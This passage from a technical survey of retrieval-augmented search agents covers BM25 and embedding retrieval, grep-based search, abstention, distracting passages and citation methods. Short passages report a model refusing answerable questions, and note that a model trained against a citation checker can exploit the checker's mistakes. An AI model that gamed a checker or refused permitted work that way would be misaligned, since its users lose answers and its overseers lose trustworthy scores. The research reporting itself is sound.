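Hsu and colleagues argue that this comparison underestimated BM25 because it used settings meant for short passages, while the documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words. Pi-Serini raises k₁, which controls how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to a document's score, from 0.9 to 25. In a document of average length, a word that occurs ten times then counts 7.4 times as much as a word that occurs once, compared with 1.7 times under the old setting. Pi-Serini also raises b, which controls how much the score is corrected for document length, from 0.4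 to 1, the full correction. With GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, the new settings raised accuracy from 64 to 82 percent.

The agent can also look further into the results of each search. The software retrieves up to 1,000 documents but shows only excerpts from the top five. One tool lets the model see more of the list, and another lets it read a document in chunks of 200 lines. With GPT-5, Pi-Serini reached 74.6 percent, slightly above the earlier result for embeddings, and the whole test cost $95 instead of $361. With GPT-5.5 it reached 83.1 percent at about 35 cents per question, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it reached 68.1 percent at 3.5 cents per question.

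However, the embedding-based agent received only five results per search and had no tools for looking further. The comparison shows that a good BM25 agent can match a basic embedding agent, but not how an embedding agent would do with the same tools. Hsu and colleagues also tuned their settings on 100 questions from the benchmark, which a developer with a new collection and no answer key could not do.

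#### Searching without an index

Li and colleagues removed the retriever. In their method, direct corpus interaction, the agent searches the files with ordinary terminal commands such as grep, which prints every line that contains a given string. For example, the agent can list the files that mention Crawley, keep those that also contain "eclectic", and read a few lines around each match. The files need no advance preparation, so any changes to them are searchable at once.

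This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 69.0 percent with an embedding retriever to 80.0 percent and cut the cost from $1,440 to $1,016. Part of the gain may come from Claude Code, the more capable agent software used only for the terminal version. But on 100 questions, a minimal agent with GPT-5.4 nano scored 61 percent with just grep and a file reader and 73 percent with a full set of commands, compared with 45 percent for an agent with the embedding retriever.

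The method does not scale and cannot work for searching the web, because a broad grep command reads the entire collection. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5 percent.

#### Combining the two

*Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes RISE, a system that uses BM25 to decide which files an agent's terminal commands can reach. Each query copies up to 1,000 documents into a working folder, where the agent can run grep any number of times. A language model adds a table of contents to each document in advance, for about a seventh of a cent per document. With GPT-5.4 mini, RISE answered 78 of 100 questions correctly at $0.28 per question. Direct interaction with the whole collection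 did equally well but cost $1.10 per question. With the weaker GPT-5.4 nano, direct interaction did slightly better, with 71 correct answers to RISE's 68.

*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes a system that uses embeddings to guide grep. The system ranks documents by their similarity to a query, runs grep on them in that order, and reranks the matching lines so that the best ones reach the model. On RISE's 100 questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 84 percent with this system and made an average of 24 tool calls, compared with 29 calls for RISE and 99 for direct interaction. After the researchers added 900,000 long, irrelevant documents, the new system scored 79 percent and RISE scored 69 percent.

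#### The case for better retrieval and reranking

The highest score on BrowseComp-Plus in these studies, 94.9 percent with GPT-5.4, comes from a system with no terminal commands. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, start from the observation that a retriever needs long passages to recognize what a text is about, while the agent needs short ones to save space. Their system works in stages:

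1. An embedding model trained for search agents selects 300 passages of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. A ColBERT-style reranker, which compares texts word piece by word piece, keeps the best ten.
3. The same comparisons show which part of each passage matches best, and the agent receives only that part, roughly a tenth of the passage.
4. If the agent needs more context, it can ask for a longer excerpt from a document it has already found. The software replaces repeated snippets with a short reference.

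Vuong and colleagues compared CORE with two other agent systems that used the same embedding index. With GPT-5.4, OpenResearcher was the better of those two and scored 91.5 percent on BrowseComp-Plus. The gap between CORE and OpenResearcher grew with the size of the collection. CORE scored 51.3 percent and OpenResearcher 42.7 percent when searching 6 million Wikipedia articles. When searching 553 million web documents, CORE scored 68.4 percent and OpenResearcher 56.1 percent, but that test had only 57 questions.

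Each part of CORE also seems to matter. Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model trained for this kind of work, reached 4.6 percent accuracy without search and 62.6 percent with embeddings alone. Adding reranking and snippets raised accuracy to 70.8 percent, and adding tools for managing context raised it to 80.1 percent. But OpenResearcher, which has no reranker and lets the agent open documents, scored 79.9 percent with the same model, so good reading tools can apparently make up for much of what a reranker adds.

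Pi-Serini scored only 73.3 percent with GPT-5.4, more than 20 points below CORE. The two tests differed in time limits and in the model that graded the answers, and possibly in how long GPT-5.4 reasoned, so BM25 doesn't necessarily account for the gap. Vuong and colleagues never tried BM25 inside CORE. Comparisons that come closer to changing only the retriever give a mixed picture:

| Model | What the agent can do with the results | BM25 | Embeddings | Reported by |
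|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Read the top five | 50.8% | 66.3% | Hsu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Read the top five | 58.3% | 73.0% | Hsu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Read the top results | 32% | 45% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Search inside 1,000 files per query (RISE) | 77% | 69% | *A New Role for Relevance* |

Embeddings are clearly better when the agent sees only a few results, since the right document has to be among them. When the agent can search through a thousand files, the exact ranking matters less, and BM25 did better in the only available comparison, which used 100 questions. A thousand files are 1 percent of BrowseComp-Plus but a tiny fraction of the web, so a web search agent needs a retriever that ranks well. The advantage of BM25 agents on this benchmark therefore probably would not carry over to web search.

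### Evidence that the agent finds but does not use

When Hsu and colleagues tested Pi-Serini with GPT-5.5, its searches returned 94.7 percent of the evidence documents. The model saw excerpts from 73.6 percent and opened or cited 58.9 percent. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because an average of 13.5 searches with 1,000 results each can cover up to 13 percent of the collection. In a test with GPT-5.4, extending the list of results from 50 to 1,000 documents captured more of the evidence, but the model looked at no more of that evidence than before.

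Some agents answer incorrectly even when they have retrieved all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions correctly when it searched with terminal commands but incorrectly when it used the embedding retriever. The retriever had found none of the gold documents for 34 of these questions, some of them for 83, and all of them for the other 59, a third of the total. Li and colleagues think terminal commands help because the agent can go straight to a few relevant lines. In their test with GPT-5.4 nano, the terminal agent came across only 28 percent of the gold documents per question, half as many as the agent with embeddings, but it answered far more questions correctly.

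An agent can also overlook good evidence because it has settled on a wrong lead. When Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the question about the artist from Crawley, its first search returned a title mentioning a musician called Renato Paris. The model made at least a dozen more searches about him, the Italian town of Forlì and various music schools, although nothing it had found matched the clues. It never searched for a town with 114,000 people. Hsu and colleagues call this "premature branch commitment" and found it often in cases where GPT-5.5 succeeded and Claude Opus 4.7 failed. A better retriever might not help, because it would return better documents about the wrong person.

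## Writing an answer from retrieved passages

Search agents and simpler answer engines sometimes answer incorrectly even when the right document is in the context window. After the search, the model receives one long text containing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question. The software may also number the passages and add their titles, addresses and dates. The instructions can be short. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) told models to answer using only the documents and to reply "Not answerable" if the documents lacked the answer.

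All the text in the context window can affect each token of the answer, so a single sentence can combine a name from the first passage, a date from the fourth and a detail the model learned in training.

### The original formula

The Facebook group that coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" used a different method. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, had the model read each passage separately and then combined the results:

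p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

- x is the question and y is a possible answer.
- z is one of the passages at the top of the retriever's list.
- p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives the passage, which grows with the inner product of the two embeddings.
- p(y|x, z) is the probability that the model writes y after reading the question and that passage alone.

Suppose the retriever gives the Millbrook library's timetable a weight of 0.6 and an old directory page 0.4. After reading the timetable, the model gives "four" a probability of 0.9 and "five" 0.05. After reading the directory, it gives them 0.1 and 0.85. The total for "four" is 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.58, and the total for "five" is 0.37. With the weights swapped, "five" would win by 0.53 to 0.42.

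Training raised the probability of the reference answers. No labels marked which passages were useful, but the query encoder learned to score passages higher when they made the reference answer more likely.

In this version, a single passage has to account for the whole answer. A second version adds up the passages again at every token:

p(y|x) = Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y_i|x, z, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

The model can take different words from different passages. When it wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*, it relied on one passage to start the first title and another to start the second. After the first word or so of each title, no passage mattered much more than the others, because the model could finish the title from memory. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question, the model still answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time.

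Today's engines usually put all the passages in one context window, so the model computes p(y|x, z₁, …, z_k) directly. It can compare two timetables, or find a town's name in one passage and its library's hours in another. In the original formula, a passage with a weight of 0.1 could contribute at most 0.1 to the probability of any answer. That limit no longer applies, because the retriever's weights don't enter the calculation, and a bad passage can also change how the model uses a good one.

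### An error budget

Suppose an engine finds the necessary evidence for 90 percent of questions. The model answers correctly 95 percent of the time when it has the evidence, and 30 percent of the time by guessing when it doesn't. The share of correct answers is

0.90 · 0.95 + 0.10 · 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885

The other 11.5 percent are wrong. Misread evidence accounts for 4.5 points of that and guesses without evidence for 7, so a tenth of the questions produce about 60 percent of the errors. Abstention changes the figures as follows:

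| What the model does | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 88.5% |
| Abstains exactly when the evidence is missing | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Abstains on 60% of questions without evidence and 3% of those with it | 84.1% | 7.2% | 8.7% | 92.2% |

Perfect abstention avoids seven wrong answers per 100 questions but loses three right ones. Under the scoring rule described earlier, this is worthwhile whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 3/7 of the credit for a right one. The last row is more realistic, because a model will sometimes misjudge whether it has the evidence.

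Better retrieval reduces wrong answers without reducing the number of correct ones. If the engine found the evidence for 95 percent of questions and answered every question, it would be wrong 8.25 percent of the time.

### Could the passages answer the question at all?

A passage can be relevant to a question and still lack the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a stricter test in *Sufficient Context*. They call the context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

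*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. The story about the room is a legend, but a passage can be sufficient without being true.

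The test doesn't require a known correct answer, so a search engine can run it before replying. When given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 percent of questions without retrieved passages and 52 percent with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Much of this decline is desirable, since the passages often supplied the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan reported that Google's smaller model Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions incorrectly with no passages and 66.1 percent with insufficient ones. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models guess more when given a passage on the right subject.

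The models still answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, and sometimes the passages supplied a fact the model lacked and it had learned the rest in training. At the upper end, an engine that always abstained when the context was insufficient would withhold more right answers than wrong ones.

Newer models can abstain much more often, sometimes too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from satellite images. When the evidence was insufficient, ten models each abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in five. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8 percent of runs on answerable questions that required it to recognize something, usually without first looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, though Claude Opus 5.5 answered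 12 of them correctly every time.

### Evidence in the wrong place

A model may fail to use the answer even when it is in the context window. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the passage with the answer moved to the middle of the context, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the effect to the mix of tasks in training. Some tasks require a model to recall much earlier text, which favors the beginning of the context, and others require recent text, which favors the end. Models trained on both kinds of task made less use of the middle.

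*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each question came with 20 documents, and the position of the one containing the answer varied among five places. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Some large models had more trouble in Arabic, where the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points. Extended reasoning before the answer made accuracy more even across positions.

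The other 19 documents were chosen at random, so they were easier to dismiss than real search results. With real results, a distracting passage is as likely as the right one to land in a position the model neglects. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research that found position bias to be marginal in practical RAG for a similar reason. Order can still influence which sources a model cites, as the rotation test with ChatGPT's model showed.

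### Near misses

Passages that merely look as if they contain the answer are a more stubborn problem. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as

DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

Researchers gave each extra passage a score from 0, if the model is certain to decline to answer, to 1, if it is certain to answer. Adding a passage that scored above 0.8 to the right passage lowered the accuracy of seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, by about 6 to 11 points. The largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent with such a passage, but only to 80.1 percent with one that scored below 0.2.

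A better search can return irrelevant passages that are more distracting to the model. Irrelevant passages near the top of the list distracted models most, and adding a reranker increased the average distracting effect in the first five positions. An irrelevant passage that resembles an answer tends both to rank highly and to mislead the model. This measurement doesn't include the benefit of reranking, which is that more of the right passages reach the model.

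Extra passages also make the context longer, so the effects of distraction and length are easy to confuse. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the number and length of passages nearly constant while varying their similarity. The small model Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer to 52.5 percent of questions when it read only the right passage, and to 24.5 percent when it also read 19 near misses. Replacing 15 of the near misses with less similar passages raised the score to 30.5 percent, so similarity caused at least 6 points of the 28-point loss.

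Larger models lose less. Luo and colleagues gave models entire documents and 270 questions:

| Documents in the context window | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one alone | 76.3% | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| With four random documents | 74.8% | 70.7% | 71.1% |
| With four documents on a similar topic | 70.7% | 68.2% | 72.6% |

For GPT-5 mini, the difference between similar and random documents was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the results for two and four extra documents. Gemini did slightly better with four similar documents than with four random ones, so the effect is small and may not apply to every model.

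### Memory against the source

The model should follow a retrieved page when the page is right and the model's memory is out of date, but rely on memory or decline to answer when the page is wrong. The text alone is often not enough to determine which case applies.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on passages with a deliberate error. Software replaced the answer in a Wikipedia passage with a wrong one of the same type, such as Anne Archer in place of the singer Tami Lynn, and put the passage among four others that lacked the answer. Setiawan instructed the models to abstain if the context did not contain enough information.

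The models answered at most 3 percent of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6 percent when they had the altered passage. Of the answers given with the altered passage, 63 percent repeated the planted error and 3 percent were correct. The models were instructed to consider whether the information was sufficient, and a false passage can contain enough information to answer a question.

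Earlier research often found the opposite. In a 2021 experiment that Setiawan describes, models tended to answer from memory even when the supplied passage gave a different name. Later work found that large models readily accepted contrary evidence if it was coherent and convincing. An engine whose model has a good memory may therefore still repeat errors from a bad page.

Models also fill gaps in the sources from memory. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions and supplied reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70 percent is enough. When the prompt merely presented the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the parts it did not cover, and Llama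 3.1 8B did so on 90 percent.

### Conflicts, old pages and merged identities

Search results often disagree. Setiawan cites an estimate that about 25 percent of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Reasoning before answering seems to help models handle these conflicts. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without it. In 38.4 percent of the cases they classified, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.

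A page can also be wrong because it is old. The United States requires labels for nine major food allergens, and the ninth, sesame, joined the list in 2023. A page from 2022 that clearly lists eight still passes the test for sufficient context. The model can select the newer page only if the software includes dates or the text reveals them. Even then, a recent article may have copied the old list.

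Some sources seem to conflict because they describe different people. Joren and colleagues give the example "What sport does Mia play?", where in one passage a Mia from New York plays basketball and in another a Mia from California plays volleyball. The search engine should describe each Mia separately or ask which one the user means. If it combines the passages into "Mia plays basketball and volleyball", it describes someone who may not exist, even though each half has a source and is true of one Mia.

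An engine can also confuse two companies with similar names, one of which has gone bankrupt. This is more likely when the engine splits pages into passages and the line that identifies the subject ends up in a different passage. Checking each atomic claim against its source can miss the error, because the mistake is in assuming that both claims concern the same person or firm. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this "entity conflation" and connects it with rulings by two German courts.

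### Lost qualifications and false premises

Mohammadi also tested a prompt that told the models to answer only from the reference material. Most of the remaining errors made a statement stronger than its source:

| Reference material | Answer |
|---|---|
| Many job sites prohibit bots | No |
| Most programs require a score of 6.5 | The score needed is 6.5 |
| A lawful basis, such as consent or a contract | You need explicit consent |

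The judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found unsupported additions of this kind in 2 percent of the covered parts for Haiku's own answers and 8 percent for Llama's. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17 and 19 percent of the same answers. Both judges' figures are uncertain: in a check of 30 parts, Mohammadi's own labels agreed with the first judge on 20 and with the second on 22, because people also find it hard to tell when a paraphrase has become too strong.

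A model can repeat a false claim even when a passage explicitly denies it. Amiraz and colleagues asked Falcon-3-3B, a small model, which film featured the song "On the Road Again". One passage gave the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*. Another said that many people wrongly believed the song came from *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

A question can contain a false assumption. "When did the Millbrook library stop opening on Sundays?" assumes that it did, and a search with those words will favor pages about closures. If the library still opens on Sundays, a good answer would say so. Joren and colleagues left out questions with false premises, so their sufficient-context experiments don't show how often models correct them.

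*When Confidence Fails* (2026) offers indirect evidence from clinical multiple-choice questions. The researchers removed the right answer, so the questions wrongly implied that one of the remaining medical options was correct. Even the better models chose "insufficient information" in fewer than 40 percent of cases. The models answered without search, and retrieved passages that contradict the premise might help a model reject it.

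### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Filtering

An engine can remove near misses before the model reads them, and the experiment by Repantis and colleagues suggests that this improves accuracy modestly. Replacing near misses with weaker passages made Phi-2 more accurate by 6 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B by 4.5 points, though Qwen's gain could be due to chance. With passages of 80 words instead of 50, Qwen's gain in exactly correct answers disappeared.

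A filter can also delete the right passage. In the error budget above, suppose that filtering raises reading accuracy from 95 to 97 percent but reduces the share of questions with evidence from 90 to 87 percent. The engine would then be right 88.3 percent of the time, slightly less than before.

#### Instructions to abstain

In one test, Mohammadi added a sentence telling the model to use only the reference material and to say so when the material did not cover part of the question. Unsupported claims about the missing parts fell from 71 percent to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 90 to 6 percent for Llama. Under the stricter judge, the new rates were 2 and 9 percent. Llama also began to withhold answers to 7 percent of the parts that the material did cover. The pilot had only 30 cases, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

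Such instructions work much less well against false passages, as the planted errors showed. Telling the models to reason about sufficiency first changed little.

#### Training

Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, each with five passages, and compared different ways of choosing the passages. On other questions from the same dataset, the results were:

| Passages used in training | Right when a passage had the answer | Right when none did | Right overall |
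|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| The top five after reranking | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Highly distracting ones, with a right passage half the time | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

Training on distracting passages helped most when no passage contained the answer. The model then ignored the passages and answered from memory. This made its answers correct more often, but a search engine that is supposed to cite sources would have none for these answers.

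Training models to abstain has been less successful. Joren and colleagues replaced some of the reference answers in the training data with "I don't know". The resulting models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reasoning models may recognize that information is missing but still give a definite answer. Reinforcement learning made this less common but did not eliminate it.

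#### A second pass

Setiawan had the models answer each question again without any passages. If a model was reasonably confident in its answer from memory and that answer disagreed with its first answer, the system abstained. This reduced the share of misleading questions it answered from 41.6 to 13.3 percent, but it also discarded many correct answers. It would reject an up-to-date page whenever the model confidently remembered the old fact. In another version, a separate model checked whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. This version kept more correct answers, but failed when the answer from memory and the altered passage contained the same error.

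The sufficient-context test can also help a system decide when to abstain. Joren and colleagues combined the test's result with the model's estimate of its confidence, and the system abstained when the combined score was too low. Among the questions it answered, the largest increase in the share of correct answers was 2 to 10 percent, depending on the model. The operator can choose the cutoff, so a medical service could abstain more often than a trivia service.

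An engine can search again instead of abstaining. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one component reads the passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing and sends the system back to look for it. In one example, the question is which of the two most-watched television finales was longer, and by how much. If the first search identifies *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* but not their running times, the system then searches for those.

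The product answered 90.1 percent of 824 such questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy up to 34 percent higher than with standard RAG. That gain also reflects better planning and more searches, so the sufficiency check accounts for only part of it.

### Reading whole documents instead

Some models accept millions of tokens, enough for many complete documents. An engine could give such a model the full text of the pages it finds instead of selecting passages. It would still need to search, because no context window can hold the whole web.

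Using whole documents keeps headings, footnotes and exceptions with the text they qualify, whereas splitting can separate them. Whole documents also suit questions about an entire document, such as how its argument develops. Reading all the documents at once let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the LIMIT questions that embedding models got wrong.

The main drawback is cost. At the GPT-5.4 price given earlier, $2.50 per million input tokens, ten passages of 300 tokens each cost less than a cent to read, while ten documents of 20,000 tokens each cost 50 cents. The discount for stored text helps little if the search retrieves different pages for every question.

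Retrieving more text also brings diminishing returns. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient context increased modestly, but raising it to 10,000 made practically no difference. Their sources were already fairly well chosen, so a poor retriever might benefit more from a higher limit.

Longer inputs can reduce accuracy even when the model finds the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between a problem's facts and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2 percent lower than with the short versions.

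Blank space had a similar effect on some models. Adding 30,000 tokens of it lowered Claude 3.5's score on the multiple-choice problems by 67.6 points, but GPT-4o's by only one. All these models are now old, and the effect of length seems to vary by model. In the newer test by Luo and colleagues, four random documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by only 1.5 points.

Language models can have more trouble finding a fact when more of the surrounding text resembles it. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) hid one fact among similar sentences. GPT-4o found the fact every time among 100 sentences, but 80 percent of the time among 300 to 1,000.

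A system can also combine selecting passages with reading whole documents. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o copy the relevant evidence from a long context, then answer from a new, shorter prompt containing it. This improved its results on a long-context benchmark by up to 4 percent.

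## How citations are attached, and what they prove

An answer engine has to connect what the model writes with the pages it retrieved. It can do this in several ways, and some products combine them:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers written with the text | The question and labeled passages | An answer with source labels | A wrong or missing label |
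| Support found afterwards | A finished answer and pages to search | The same answer with links, sometimes revised | A page that merely resembles the claim, or the one page that agrees with a mistake |
| Exact quotation | Documents divided into numbered pieces | An answer with verbatim source text | A quotation that lacks its context or doesn't prove the claim |
| Training with a checker | Trial answers and a checker's scores | A model whose citations the checker accepts more often | Anything the checker misses |

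### Markers written with the text

OpenAI advises developers to give each source a short label, such as "block5". The model writes the label after a statement, and software turns it into a link. The software can reject a label that matches no source, but not a label for the wrong source. The model makes more mistakes when the label format is unfamiliar, especially if it does little reasoning before it answers.

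In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what leads a model to cite. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other and measured how likely it was to open a citation rather than end the sentence. This depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Citing therefore seems to be partly separate from answering, at least in this small model on one-fact questions.

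*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) found a similar separation on legal questions. One added sentence allowed models to reason without naming an article of law if they were unsure of its number. In three models, the share of answers that cited an article fell from 71–90 percent to about 5 percent, while accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points.

### Support found afterwards

Some systems write the answer first and then look for sources. They may search the original passages or a new set, and a checker can reject sources that don't support the claim. The checker is often an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that drafts an answer, selects evidence, and uses such a model to check the statements from both steps before it writes the final version. Citation quality fell sharply when the researchers removed the check.

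Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods that cite during writing with four that add citations afterwards. On ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers, the most advanced method that adds citations afterwards included 75 percent of the reference sources, while its counterpart that cites during writing included 37 percent. But on a set of factual claims, citing during writing scored higher for correct citations, with 94 percent compared with 75 percent. Human judges found that the evidence backed every claim in 78 percent of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of those cited during writing. The methods also differed in how they retrieved and checked evidence, so timing alone may not explain these differences.

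Searching for sources that support a draft can also leave a mistake in place. If the draft wrongly has the Millbrook library closing at five on Sundays, the search may find an outdated directory with the same time rather than the library's own timetable.

### Exact quotation

DeepMind restricted the output of GopherCite, an early example from 2022, so that each quotation matched a retrieved document word for word. This prevents misquotation, but the model can still use an accurate quotation to support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan.

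Anthropic's *Citations* describes a present-day version in which software divides a document into sentences, the model points to one or more of them, and the software copies out the text. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic promised that citations would contain "valid pointers" to the documents. The interface doesn't guarantee a citation for every statement. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that having the software copy the text saves developers the complex work of building this safeguard themselves.

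Some interfaces link part of an answer to a source without quoting the source. Google links a span of the answer to a web address, and the "cited text" in its sample code is the answer's own wording. OpenAI's web search returns a web address, a title and a position in the answer. In both cases the reader still has to find the evidence on the page.

A model can also write the quotation. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) requires a document label and a verbatim excerpt after every claim. In one variant, software replaces an inexact excerpt with the most similar text in the document. The replacement is a real quotation, but it may not support the claim. If the model invented "Sunday: noon to four", for example, the closest match might be Saturday's hours.

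### Training with a checker

A developer can have a model write many cited answers, score the citations with a checker, and train the model to produce more answers like those that score well. This should reduce unsupported statements, but the model can raise its score by making safer claims or by exploiting the checker's mistakes. It also gets full credit for recalling a fact from memory and then citing a page that supports it.

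SelfCite, a method from 2025, instead rewards a citation if the statement becomes less likely when the cited text is removed and stays likely when only the cited text remains. This comes closer to rewarding reliance on the source, though the tests described below show that the measure is imperfect.

### Invented and dead links

A model that writes a web address itself produces it piece by piece, like any other text. Addresses follow patterns, such as a site name, a year and a few words from a headline, so a model can write a plausible one for a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents, all now superseded. They counted a broken link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page, and as stale if it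 had one.

Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links were broken, and 3 to 13 percent appeared to be invented. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3 percent, and gave about 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, and most of its broken links were stale. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents blend address patterns from several pages, and that OpenAI's agent may have been limited to pages it had visited, but they could not inspect either system.

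They describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower, because a real page that the archive never copied also counts as invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) shows how much an incomplete record can matter. Researchers checked the same machine-written legal citations against two versions of a national registry. The apparent rate of invented citations was 15 to 21 percent with one version and 0.1 to 1.1 percent with the other.

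Checking links before showing them works well if the model acts on the result. With a link-checking tool, the share of GPT-5.1's links that were broken fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still broken.

An engine can rule out invented links by having the model cite pages only by label and taking the addresses from its list of retrieved pages. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, all the addresses ChatGPT cited belonged to pages it had retrieved. But a cited page may have disappeared since the engine indexed it. Even a working link can lead to a page that is wrong, doesn't support the statement or had no influence on it.

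### Page, passage or sentence

The smaller the cited unit, the less a reader has to read. At 240 words a minute, checking ten citations would take roughly this long:

| Cited unit | Assumed length | Reading time for ten | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 2,000 words | 83 minutes | Finding the relevant part |
| Passage | 120 words | 5 minutes | Some irrelevant text, and perhaps a missing heading |
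| Sentence | 24 words | 1 minute | Little context: which library "closes at four"? |

The last row holds only if one sentence is enough and the model picks the right one. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having four models answer questions about long documents divided into units of 1 to 32 sentences. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality, a score that combines relevance and support, was usually highest with units of four to eight sentences. Among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, the score for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.37 with single-sentence units to 0.67 with eight-sentence units. Choosing the best unit size for each model changed the correctness of its answers by less than 5 percent.

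Some of this gain comes from the scoring, which counts a whole unit as relevant if any part of it is. Wang and colleagues reply that their measure of overall support, which doesn't have this bias, also falls when units get very large. This shows that units can be too big, but not how much of the improvement over single sentences comes from the scoring.

The researchers didn't measure how long people took to check citations. When they labeled examples themselves, they often had to read the text surrounding citations of one or two sentences. With citations of 16 or more sentences, the main work was finding the relevant part. Models told to cite single sentences sometimes gave about nine scattered ones for a statement, and fewer than 40 percent of them were relevant. OpenAI recommends passages as the default. An interface could also highlight the key sentence in each passage, so that readers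 can find the evidence and still see its context.

### Did the model use the source?

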